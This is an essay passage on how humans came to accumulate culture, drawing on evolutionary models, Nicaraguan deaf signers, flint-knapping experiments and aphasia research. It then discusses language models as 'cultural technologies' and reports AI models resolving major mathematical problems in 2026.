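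Boyd and Richerson's 1996 paper explains why selection may not favour accurate copying when it is rare. Suppose that the brain tissue needed for accurate copying lowers an animal's fitness by 2 units. Its companions have only simple techniques, and discovering these alone would lower its fitness by 1. The first good copier avoids the loss of 1 but takes the loss of 2, so selection works against it. In a population that had copied well for a thousand generations, the same ability might give access to techniques that raise fitness by 20. But selection can't favour an ability for its usefulness to distant descendants, so good copying must first spread for some other reason. Boyd and Richerson suggested that it might have begun as a by-product. Selection may have favoured animals that were better at guessing what others intended, because this helped them compete or cooperate, and the same skill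 may have made them better copiers.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues simulated another evolutionary path in 2018. Their *cultural brain hypothesis* holds that brains grew because they let animals acquire and store useful knowledge, whatever its source. Each simulated individual inherits a brain size, a tendency to learn alone or from others, a tendency to learn from individuals other than its parent (which represents a longer childhood), and some skill at identifying who knows most. Individuals are born, learn, sometimes move to another group, and then survive or die. A larger brain can hold more knowledge and helps with individual learning, but it makes death more likely because it uses so much energy. Knowledge makes death less likely, and a group with more knowledge can support more members.

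The species begins with individuals that learn mostly alone, so the first knowledge doesn't depend on copying. Whether copying then spreads depends heavily on how accurate it is. Suppose an individual can learn 5 units alone and the best-informed member of its group knows 6. Copying at 70% accuracy yields 4.2 units, which is worse than learning alone. Copying at 90% yields 5.4, and the copier can add anything it then works out alone. The next generation has a better-informed individual to copy, the benefits of larger brains come to outweigh their drawbacks, and larger groups offer more individuals to learn from.

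In most of the simulations this process stops early, with moderate-sized brains and a mixture of both kinds of learning. It continues past that point only under a narrow set of conditions. Copying has to be accurate, and the environment has to be rich enough for knowledge to make up for the demands of a larger brain. Reproduction can't be too concentrated in a few individuals. Individual learning must also be good enough to produce something worth copying, but not so good that nobody needs to copy. The need to meet all these conditions together could explain why so few species have evolved this way, although each seems fairly ordinary on its own.

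So even in a model by leading defenders of the cultural account, a fairly capable individual learner has to come first. The model also can't explain an important part of the problem, how a species came to copy well, because Muthukrishna and colleagues set the accuracy of copying in each simulated world and did not let it evolve. It can only show what happens once a species copies well.

### What the larger brain was for

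Hominin brains grew from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to about 1,350 today, and the modern brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. An organ that uses so much energy must have given hominins a large benefit. That benefit was better reasoning according to the brainpower account, and more capacity to store what others could teach them according to the cultural account.

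Comparisons with other primates don't settle the question. Singh and colleagues note that primates with larger brains innovate more often, which fits the brainpower account. But Simon Reader and Laland found in 2002 that larger-brained primates also learn from one another more often, and that the two behaviors are correlated across species.

The timing of brain growth fits neither account well. People were making stone tools by 2.6 million years ago, before most of that growth, so larger brains could have been a response to a life that depended on learned skills. But the hand axe then changed fairly little for more than a million years while brains kept growing. One would expect the tools to show more accumulated culture if brains were growing to hold it, or more inventions if brains were growing to reason better. Defenders of either account can reply that much of what people knew, for instance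 about plants or animal tracks, would have left no trace.

Some people already had brains of about modern size 300,000 years ago, and nearly all the technology that now sets humans apart came later. Brain size therefore can't explain the rise of that technology, but cultural accumulation can, perhaps together with changes in how brains were organised. For the earlier tripling of brain size, Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner calculated in 2018 which mix of challenges would make a human-sized brain worth the energy it uses. The best match was about 60% finding food and coping with the environment, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups. In their model, though, brains reach human size only if skills keep improving well into adulthood, which they suggested culture may have made possible. The result partly supports both individual brainpower and cultural accumulation, and brain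 growth alone doesn't favour either.

### Imitation as a learned skill

In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children learn to imitate from the people around them, much as they learn to read. She rejects the assumption, behind most of this discussion, that evolution gave humans a special ability to imitate. Reading shows that culture can produce a specialised mental skill. Literate adults have a patch of the brain that specialises in written words, in nearly the same place from one reader to the next. Genes for reading can't explain it, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and until recently most people's ancestors couldn't read.

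Imitation is hard because one's own actions look different from other people's. A baby can see its mother stick out her tongue, but it can't see its own. To copy her, it has to connect a sight with a feeling in its mouth. On Heyes's account, these connections form whenever seeing an action and doing it go together, which happens often in human life. Adults constantly imitate babies, people sing and dance in time with one another, and many homes have mirrors. This is ordinary associative learning, the same kind that lets a dog connect a sound with food.

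If this is right, training should change the connections. In a 2007 experiment by Caroline Catmur, Heyes and Vincent Walsh, people practised moving their little finger whenever they saw someone move an index finger, and vice versa. Normally, watching an index finger move primes the muscle of the watcher's own index finger. After the training, it primed the little-finger muscle instead. Other evidence comes from newborns. Since the 1970s many psychologists had believed that babies imitate faces within days of birth, but when Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies four times in their first nine weeks, they found no sign of it. Singh and colleagues add that learning from others and learning alone use much of the same brain machinery in animals from flies to people. Bumblebees seem to copy one another simply because they have learned to associate other bees with food.

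In *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Birch and Heyes (2020) use this idea to solve the start-up problem in steps, each of which brings an immediate benefit.

1. Children learn skills from their parents, and useful skills spread because families that have them raise more children. Some dolphins in Australia's Shark Bay may be at this stage. They wear sponges on their beaks to search the sea floor, a technique that daughters learn from their mothers.
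2. Children pick up from their parents whom to watch, by following where the parents look.
3. People with better working memory follow explicit rules, such as learning to make stone tools from whoever makes the most symmetrical ones. Birch and Heyes suspect that this was possible by about 700,000 years ago.
4. Experts now compete for learners, so an improvement can spread within a generation without anyone having more children.
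5. Imitation and other skills for learning from people spread in the same way, as part of the culture.

In this account, genes matter mainly because they gave people larger brains, longer childhoods and better general abilities, such as working memory and self-control. Birch and Heyes offer the account as a hypothesis worth testing, and much of the evidence for its early steps comes from living children and animals.

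Heyes's critics dispute both her evidence and what follows from it. Andrew Meltzoff, who had reported imitation in newborns in 1977, reanalysed the data on the 106 babies with several colleagues and argued that the babies did copy one gesture, sticking out the tongue. The finger experiment shows that experience can change the connections, but not that it created them. The philosophers Aida Roige and Peter Carruthers object to the choice between instincts and gadgets, since a skill can depend on learning and still rest on genes that evolved to support it. If imitation was as valuable as the cultural account implies, selection had a long time to favour babies who picked it up quickly. Birch and Heyes reply that present-day evidence points to little genetic specialisation, but this is hard to establish, because genes that make a skill easier to learn may look just like genes for learning in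 general.

If Heyes is right, evolution produced a powerful general learner with a long childhood among tolerant adults, and culture then made it a good copier. This would support the brainpower account of what evolution had to produce, and suggest that an AI developer needs a strong general learner more than a special copying mechanism. It would also extend the cultural account, because people would learn even the ability to learn well from others from one another. If her critics are right, evolution produced a specialised copier, but Derex's reply and the simulations still suggest that copying alone would not have been enough.

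## Is language the decisive step? Deaf children without a language, and a stone-tool experiment

A species that copies only moderately well might still build up knowledge if its members could tell one another what to do. A cook who says a root must soak for two days passes on a step that a watcher could easily miss, and she can do so even when there is no root in sight. Some scholars think language made cumulative culture possible. Others think people already learned much from one another before they could talk, and that language was one result of that learning.

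The linguist Derek Bickerton took the first view. In *Adam's Tongue* (2009), he proposed that early humans had to recruit help to drive predators off large carcasses, and that their signals about a carcass out of sight grew into a "protolanguage" of words without grammar. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued in *The Symbolic Species* (1997) that the hard step was learning symbols, which get much of their meaning from their relations to other symbols, and that selection then reshaped the brain to handle them. Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky also put language first, but mainly as a way of thinking. In *Why Only Us* (2016), they suggest that a small genetic change gave someone an operation called Merge, which combines two items into a unit that can combine with others, as "red" and "apple" make a phrase that can go with "eat". On their account, Merge first served private thought, and speech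 came later.

Michael Tomasello, one of the psychologists who introduced the term "cumulative culture", thinks that people who cooperated towards shared goals began to point and mime, and that conventional words developed from those gestures. Henrich treats languages as products of cumulative culture, which speakers improved over generations much as hunters improved bows. *The origins of language in teaching* argues that signals had to be learnable so that communication could keep up with fast-changing tool use and foraging traditions. It rejects climate as the explanation because climate changed too slowly and would have favoured learned communication in other primates too.

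### A playground in Managua

At least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents who don't know a sign language. A profoundly deaf child in such a family may grow up with no language at all, and many of these children invent gestures, known as *homesign*. The gestures have some structure, such as a regular order that their mothers' gestures lack. But relatives only partly share the system, and each homesigner has a different one.

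Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans rarely met one another. A school for deaf children opened in Managua in 1977 with 25 pupils. It had 100 by 1979, and by 1983 it and a new vocational school together served more than 400. The teachers tried to teach lip-reading and spoken Spanish, with little success. But the children gestured to one another on the buses and in the school grounds, and a simple shared sign language soon emerged. New pupils arrived every year and learned it from those already there.

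Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, asked who was adding the grammar. They showed 24 signers a two-minute cartoon and filmed each one retelling it to a deaf friend. In many sign languages, a signer can make "see" and "pay" toward the same spot to show that somebody saw and paid the same man. People who had joined the community by 1983 used this device 0.63 times per verb, and later arrivals used it 0.88 times. The increase came from signers who had joined by the age of ten. Among those who joined after that age, the later arrivals used it no more often than the earlier ones.

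The younger group had therefore gone beyond the people they learned from, despite having signed for only eight years on average, compared with fourteen for the older group. Each combination of group and age had about four people, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is hard to explain if children merely copy what they see.

According to Senghas and Coppola, nobody has ever found a person who created a complete language alone. Nicaraguan Sign Language is thus one of the clearest known examples of cumulative culture in the strict sense, and researchers watched much of it happen. It supports Henrich's claim that groups can build a language by learning from one another. It also shows how much individual children contribute, since they made the signs more regular without instruction. But we can't infer how long the first grammar took to develop from how quickly these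 children built one, because they had modern human brains and human ancestors may have been using language for a very long time before them.

### Counting past three

Some deaf Nicaraguans never reached the school and still use only homesign as adults. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues tested four of them, aged 20 to 29, in *Number without a language model* (2011). They had paid jobs and hearing friends. All four could recognise coins and notes and tell which was worth more.

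The homesigners had trouble with exact numbers. When they saw cards with up to three objects, they always held up the right number of fingers. With larger sets they usually came close but were exactly right only 44% of the time, however long they looked. One man retelling a story about ten sheep held up nine fingers. The researchers also knocked on a participant's fist and asked for the same number of knocks back, or laid out poker chips to be matched. Across these tasks, the homesigners got 33% of the sets above three exactly right. Hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school got 91%, and two deaf users of American Sign Language got 94%.

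The homesigners estimated about as well as the hearing adults. When they saw a card for only a second or two and had to guess, the homesigners were right 31% of the time on the larger sets and the hearing adults 34%. The hearing adults were more accurate when there was time to count. The homesigners also understood that a set has an exact number. When the experimenter put objects in a box and only stirred them, the homesigners nearly always repeated the finger gesture they had first seen, but they never repeated it when she removed an object or doubled the number.

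They lacked a reliable procedure for finding the number. Hearing children get this tool when adults teach them to recite "one, two, three". The Pirahã of the Amazon, who have a full language but no words for exact numbers, show a similar pattern on the matching tasks, so grammar alone evidently doesn't supply the procedure. Spaepen and colleagues leave open whether spoken or signed number words are necessary, since written numerals, tallies or an abacus might do the same job.

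The result supports the cultural account quite strongly. Four capable adults knew that exact quantities mattered, had fingers to count on and lived among people who counted every day, yet none had developed a general method of counting. Missing out on language early may do wider damage. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* (2025) reports that deaf children who were exposed to their first language late had difficulty even with small numbers, which most researchers had thought people could handle without language. The adult homesigners did well with such numbers, so the children may eventually catch up.

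### Knowing that someone else is wrong

A teacher benefits from noticing what a learner wrongly believes. Psychologists test this ability with stories about false beliefs. In the version that Scientific American describes, a boy leaves the room and another boy moves his toy. The participant then chooses between two pictures, one of the first boy looking where he left the toy and one of him looking where it is now.

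In *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave a test of this kind to users of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Adults who had learned its early form as children had few signs for thinking or knowing, and failed the test. Over the next two years, some signers' language developed, and their understanding of false beliefs improved with it. Because the same people changed, this is better evidence than a comparison between groups, though other parts of their lives may also have changed.

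Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tried to remove as much language as possible from the test. They offered participants plates of one, two and four biscuits. Everyone chose the plate of four, but those biscuits turned out to be ceramic. Participants then won a little money if they correctly predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. In a second test, a matchbox contained a key. No homesigner passed either test, while the other two groups did somewhat better.

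| | Homesigners | First users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | Unschooled hearing adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the biscuit test | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Passed the matchbox test | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Passed the photograph test | All | All | All |

In the photograph test, the experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the undeveloped picture would show. Every homesigner knew that it would show the duck. So they could keep an outdated image in mind, even though they did not predict what someone with an outdated belief would do.

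But at least half of the hearing adults, who had spoken Spanish all their lives, also failed. Some of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than a lack of language, perhaps unfamiliarity with tests. The samples are also tiny. If language made no difference, all four passes on the biscuit test would still go to the hearing adults by chance about 14% of the time. Research on deaf children strengthens the case for an effect of language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) cites studies in which children with delayed language were late to understand false beliefs, even in tests that used very few words.

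These results count against the view that a full understanding of other minds had to come before language. They count less against Tomasello's view, because homesigners do share goals, work with others and make themselves understood. They also learn trades and handle money, so they must learn a lot by watching other people. But both the trades and the money come from a society that has language. The homesigners show that one person can take part in a complex culture without a full language, but they leave open whether a whole population without one could have built that culture.

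### Why Genie is weaker evidence

Popular discussions of this question often mention Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her tied up in a bedroom for most of her childhood. When the authorities found her in 1970, she was 13 and hardly spoke. She later learned many words but little grammar. Some people take her case as proof that a child who misses language early can never fully acquire it, or that a mind without language barely develops.

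Her father had also beaten her for making noise, fed her badly and kept her from almost all contact with people and objects. Any of this could have harmed her development, and researchers never established whether she had been disabled from birth. After her rescue she moved between foster homes, and carers in at least one of them mistreated her. Victor, a boy villagers found living wild in southern France around 1800, presents a similar problem, because his family may have abandoned him for being disabled. The Nicaraguan homesigners lacked a language too, but they had families, friends and ordinary work. They also did as well as their hearing siblings and friends at mentally rotating shapes, so a general disability is unlikely to explain their results.

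### Two tonnes of flint

If language spread because it helped people pass on skills, it should make an ancient skill easier to teach. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*. They chose the oldest widespread stone technology, the Oldowan, in which a toolmaker strikes sharp flakes from a stone core. The 184 participants, students at the University of St Andrews in Scotland, used two tonnes of flint.

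Each student had five minutes to learn, then made as many good flakes as possible from one core, and then tutored the next student. Trained toolmakers started the chains, which ran to five or ten people. In the first condition, students saw only the tutor's finished flakes and had to work out the rest (reverse engineering). In the second, they could watch the tutor. In the third, the tutor could also slow down and adjust the student's grip. The fourth added gestures, and the fifth added speech. The table gives the estimates for the first student in a chain.

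| | Flakes only | Watching | Basic teaching | Gestures | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total quality of flakes | 13.0 | 15.7 | 15.4 | 19.8 | 23.6 |
| Number of usable flakes | 15.8 | 18.3 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| Share of flakes that were usable | 55% | 58% | 72% | 72% | 73% |
| Blows that produced a usable flake | 3% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% |

Watching alone helped very little, probably because the blow is too quick for a novice to see what matters. Speech nearly doubled the total quality and tripled the share of successful blows. But basic teaching, which involves no language, produced the largest rise in the share of usable flakes. Morgan and colleagues argue that toolmaking could have favoured teaching first, then gestures and eventually speech, over perhaps two million years, because each richer form of communication brought a further benefit. Better tools would in turn have made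 better teaching more valuable. They also suggest that poor transmission helps explain why Oldowan tools changed so little for 700,000 years.

The benefits faded along the chains, and by the fifth student all five groups did about equally well. The spoken advice had also become shorter and less accurate. Students soon stopped passing on the right angle for the core's edge, but kept the simpler advice about striking near the edge. Morgan and colleagues blame the five-minute limit, since real toolmakers take years to learn. They acknowledge that the methods might produce equal results after much longer training, but expect the gap to widen first.

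Other researchers are more cautious about speech. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (2018) points out that only six to eight students in each condition learned directly from a trained tutor, and that the advantage of full language was not statistically significant. Morgan and colleagues find strong evidence that speech beat gesture across all six of their measures together, but on any one measure the plausible ranges overlap widely. In two earlier experiments with more advanced stone tools, students who heard an explanation made tools much like those of students who saw only gestures. In one of these experiments, the students who heard an explanation followed the teacher's technique more closely but lacked the skill to carry it out. In *Teaching to make stone tools* (2017), Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera compared watching, gestures and speech with 30 beginners and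 took their results to support a link between toolmaking and language.

A deeper problem is that all the participants had talked since early childhood. They were used to learning from explanations, and even those who taught by gesture were used to thinking about teaching in words. Human ancestors who had never spoken might have been far better at learning by eye. The students who saw only finished flakes also made nearly 16 usable ones each, and students further down those chains did no worse. A modern adult who knows that the task is to hit one stone with another may need hardly any social learning to make simple flakes. The experiment makes a good case that spoken teaching would have been useful to early toolmakers, but it can't show whether toolmaking caused language to evolve.

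### Thinking without words

Berwick and Chomsky defend a stronger version of the language-first view, in which language gives humans a new way to think. Adults who lose their language provide one test of this claim. A stroke can leave a person with severe *aphasia*, unable to form or understand sentences. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review cases in which such people could still do arithmetic, reason about causes, plan, find their way and work out what somebody else believed. *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (2021) describes two patients who couldn't correctly name a single picture aloud but still understood pictured events as well as healthy people did.

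Brain scans of healthy people show much the same separation. A set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds to spoken, written and signed sentences but is largely inactive when people do mathematics, solve logic puzzles or read computer code. Conversely, some people with genetic disorders or brain injuries speak well but have trouble reasoning.

But not everyone with aphasia reasons well. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that patients with worse language also tend to do worse on hard puzzles, such as finding the missing piece of a pattern. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that the brain areas for language and reasoning lie close together, so one stroke often damages both. This is a good reply because a few patients who reason normally without language are enough to show that adults don't need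 language for those tasks.

However, these patients had used language for decades before their strokes, and it may have helped to build abilities that no longer depend on it. Homesigners are a better test of that possibility. They reason well about many things, but have trouble with exact numbers and possibly with false beliefs. Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, defends a position close to Chomsky's and argues that language creates thoughts, which people use mainly to communicate with themselves. A defender of Merge could add that aphasia damages only the link between Merge and words. But then it is hard to say what evidence could count against Merge, unless somebody can identify it in the brain separately from both language and reasoning.

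Fedorenko and colleagues reject the idea that humans think in language, but they give language a central role in human success. They think people probably could not have built civilisations without the cumulative culture that language let them pass on. Their view combines parts of both accounts, since it holds that individuals reason without words but use words to share the results.

### How old is language?

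Nobody knows when people began to talk, because speech leaves no fossils. Fedorenko and colleagues cite estimates from 100,000 to a million years ago, and Morgan and colleagues cite proposals from about two million to 50,000 years ago. Genetics gives a rough minimum age for language. Every known human population has language, and in 2025 Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues estimated that the ancestors of living people first split into lasting separate groups about 135,000 years ago. The capacity for language was probably in place by then, since otherwise it would have had to evolve more than once.

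If language began late, people made stone tools for more than two million years, and hand axes for well over a million, before they had it. Social learning of some kind must then have come first, even if language later caused a sudden change. If language began early, talking people made much the same hand axe for hundreds of thousands of years, so language can't have been enough to set off rapid cultural accumulation. A gradual start to language is compatible with either pattern. Morgan and colleagues think that a simple form of symbolic communication may have existed by 1.7 million years ago, when hand axes appeared, and that modern language came much later.

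### What text leaves out

If Bickerton or Deacon is right, a language model starts in a good position, because it learns from language, the medium that let humans accumulate knowledge. Text also richly records the relations among symbols that Deacon considers the hard part. The homesigners' difficulty with numbers shows what a learner can gain from language. Counting is apparently hard to invent alone, even in a society full of numbers, but number words and worked examples of their use appear throughout a model's training text.

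Berwick and Chomsky's account is less favourable to language models, because it treats sentences as only the outward product of an inner operation, and a program might produce the sentences without the operation. Chomsky has argued that language models reveal little about human language because they could learn languages that are impossible for humans just as easily. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested small models on artificial languages of this kind in 2024, and the models learned them less readily than English, which counts against his argument.

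If social learning came before language, text leaves out much of what people teach one another. The St Andrews researchers transcribed 1,481 remarks from their spoken lessons. Someone with only those transcripts would learn that the angle of the edge matters, but would have no demonstrations to watch, no tutor to correct their grip and no flint to practise on. This suggests that developers will need video, robots or some other source of practice for an AI to master manual skills. Text leaves out less in mathematics or programming, where experts already pass on much of what they know in writing.

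The evidence from aphasia is also a reason not to take fluent text as proof of good reasoning, since people can have one without the other. But a language model doesn't have to separate language from reasoning as the brain does, and it may learn some reasoning as it learns to predict text.

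## Language models as heirs of human culture

People had already worked out most of what a language model learns in pretraining. Textbooks, repair manuals, court judgments and forum arguments record the results of cumulative culture, and a model that trains on them learns socially, much as a student does by reading. The model picks up existing results this way, but whether it also gains the ability to produce new ones depends on what text preserves and on what a model has to learn in order to predict it.

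### How predicting text can teach a method

Suppose the training text contains many sums of two three-digit numbers. There are 810,000 such sums (900 × 900). A model could store the answers in the text and guess the rest, but column addition needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying, and it also works for sums that never appeared. Training strengthens whatever lowers the prediction error, so if parts of this method develop in the model, they tend to stay.

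In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on 30% of the possible sums on a clock face with 113 hours. The network first memorised those sums and failed on the others, but much later it got nearly all of them right. The researchers examined its inner workings and found that it turned each number into an angle and added the angles as rotations. The training data contained only questions and answers, so the network had found the method itself.

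Text often shows methods more directly. To predict the next line of a worked solution, a model has to anticipate what a competent person would do next. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), a survey of AI research, treats pretraining as imitative learning but suggests that it may be what Tomasello calls emulation, in which the learner reproduces a result without copying the actions that produced it. Nanda's network fits that description. A model trained on worked solutions comes closer to imitation, although the written steps may differ from the writer's reasoning.

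Manual skills such as toolmaking are hard to convey in text. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, point out that people learn even language by interacting with others and using several senses, while models depend mainly on text. Text also leaves out most failures. A published proof shows the approach that worked and omits weeks of failed attempts, so a model trained on finished work sees few examples of someone noticing a mistake and starting again. Some examples survive in forum threads and in the saved versions of computer programs. Reinforcement learning can fill part of the gap, because the model makes its own mistakes and training makes them less likely.

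Pretraining also lacks much of the selection that the cultural account relies on. The young hunter in Boyd and colleagues' example copies the uncle whose bow shoots farther. A text predictor does well by matching whatever people wrote, and a popular mistake can be as predictable as the truth. Developers restore some selection by filtering the training text and later by rewarding answers that human raters or automatic checks approve.

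The comparison with a child is also imperfect because a newborn has a brain shaped by natural selection, while a model starts from random numbers. Pretraining may therefore have to provide some of what evolution gives a child, as well as what a teacher does. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* mentions this idea but identifies no experiments that bear on it.

### Models as a kind of library

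In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) call language models "cultural technologies", like writing, print and libraries, which help people access what others already know. Discovering something new takes a different process, in which a learner acts on the world, sees what happens and revises its picture of what causes what. The researchers argue that nothing in the training of a text predictor is designed to do this. Alison Gopnik, a Berkeley psychologist who studies how children learn about causes, thinks it is a mistake to ask how intelligent these models are.

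They allow that imitation can handle some new cases. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They call this interpolation, because it stays within what the person already understands about ladders. Innovation requires a causal idea that goes beyond the examples.

To test the difference, the researchers gave people and models a goal without the usual tool for it, such as drawing a circle without a compass. In that example, the choices were a ruler, a teapot and a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help draw a circle, while the teapot has a round base that can be traced. In a separate part of the study, participants chose the object that went best with a compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models.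 Each model answered every question six times, once for each order of the three objects.

| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that would do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73% | 59% |
| Claude (2023 version) | 70% | 58% |
| FLAN-T5 | 75% | 46% |
| text-davinci-003 | 60% | 9% |

Random choice would score 33% at finding a substitute. The oldest OpenAI model tested, text-davinci-003, scored far lower, so it must have been biased toward the wrong object, as one would expect of a program that relies on which words occur together. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later, scored 76%. Given the margins of error that Yiu and colleagues report, a gap as large as that between GPT-4 and the children would appear about 8% of the time even if there were no real difference.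 They acknowledge that GPT-4 did better and say they can't tell whether its training on images or on human feedback was responsible.

The other test used a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when the right block or combination of blocks is on it. Four-year-olds who could play with the machine worked out which blocks were blickets. The researchers then described the children's trials in words to several models, including ChatGPT and Google's LaMDA, and asked the same questions. The models failed to find the underlying rule. Because they could not choose their own experiments, this tested their ability to draw conclusions from evidence. Two reinforcement learning programs also did poorly, although they had practised on every possible rule, so the failure wasn't limited to systems that learn from text. Some of the language models cited the team's earlier blicket papers, which shows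 how hard it is to keep a published test unfamiliar to the models.

The political scientist Henry Farrell stated the strictest version of this view in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. He wrote that a language model can't discover anything that its training text doesn't at least imply. A model also introduces noise as it passes culture on, and Farrell compared its false statements to the copying errors through which small societies have lost difficult tools.

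Two years after the teapot study, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) widened the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a buyer can use it without learning the details. A model similarly condenses a huge body of text and loses some of it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the chatbot's answers. Farrell and colleagues expected models to be least accurate in situations that were entirely new or rare in their training data, and denied that larger models would turn into intelligent agents. But they thought that people might use models to find unnoticed connections between fields, and that some other kind of AI might one day find things out for itself.

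One of the co-authors, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, took the argument further in a March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*. He describes generative AI as a way of retrieving and combining information by formula, and calls it mechanised tradition. He thinks much of human culture is formulaic too, so he doesn't mean this as an insult. He quotes the historian Jacques Barzun, who in 1959 distinguished *intellect* from *intelligence*. Intellect is the shared stock of knowledge, symbols and chains of reasoning that a society hands down. Intelligence belongs to individuals and dies with them unless they put it into some lasting form. The alphabet began as a series of intelligent acts and is now part of intellect, available to people who could never have invented it.

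Barzun's distinction between intellect and intelligence resembles the one between the cultural and brainpower accounts. In his terms, the cultural-technology view holds that language models have a great deal of human intellect but no intelligence of their own.

### What the models proved in 2026

Eight months after Shalizi's talk, AI models were settling mathematical questions that specialists had failed to settle for decades. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

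The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the permanent differs only in having plus signs throughout, but this makes it much harder to compute. For a table with 30 rows, the determinant takes about 10,000 multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent take on the order of 2³⁰, or about a billion, steps. Anthropic's model proved that any procedure that computes the permanent of a table with n rows using additions and multiplications needs at least about exp(c(ln n)^(4/3)) of them, where c is a positive constant. This grows faster than every fixed power of n, because a power such as n⁵ equals exp(5 ln n), and (ln n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of ln n.

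Both proofs use an elaborate method to shorten the supposed procedure, then finish with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Georg Cantor used it in 1891 to show that no list can contain every real number, by constructing a number that differs from each entry in at least one digit. The models learned this trick from human mathematics, as students do, and the difficult part was finding a way to apply it. Their proofs took a more direct route than Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme that people had developed largely for this problem. If OpenAI's model worked independently, the two proofs also resemble the cases where several people independently invented the same thing, which Henrich and Muthukrishna cite as a sign that the necessary ideas were already in circulation.

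The next result is harder to describe as a summary of what people had written. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and mathematicians had been trying to find ω since the 1960s. The method taught in school gives 3, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that gives about 2.81. Many experts were confident that the true value was 2, so a system that only reproduced the balance of expert opinion would have given that answer. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson reports that OpenAI proved ω to be exactly 9/4. He had doubted that it was 2, but had thought that proving any higher value might be nearly as hard as the P versus NP problem.

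Expert opinion was little help with the invariant subspace problem either, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) recounts. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. In a space with finitely many dimensions (and complex numbers as coordinates), every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether all operators on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles, similarly preserve some closed subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that they do, but withdrew it because it had a gap. Per Enflo announced the same answer in 2023, but other mathematicians never accepted his proof. In November 2026 an internal version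 of Anthropic's model Claude found an operator that preserves no such subspace. The paper is five pages long. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) ran the formal proof through three independent checking programs and confirmed that its statement concerns Hilbert spaces.

This case has an unusually clear record of what the model inherited. Nine days before it found the proof, Claude read a construction that an OpenAI model had produced in October for an easier problem. The construction was an operator made of blocks, separated by projections that commute with it, meaning that the operator and a projection can be applied in either order with the same result. Each such projection picks out a subspace that the operator preserves, so the construction could not settle the harder problem. Claude instead linked copies of one block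 through small disturbances, which left no such subspace. It had started from a recent idea that came from another machine, though one trained on human mathematics.

The successes extended beyond a few famous problems. In October, OpenAI posted results on 372 open problems by a single unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, fully solving about 6% and making partial progress on another 3%. Each result took around three hours of ordinary computing time, which rules out the huge teams of AI agents that OpenAI had used on an earlier problem. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions. By early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months,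 more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. Some of these solutions came from people who relied heavily on AI. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models. Aaronson announced the proof in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), mocking a 2021 label for programs that string words together without understanding them.

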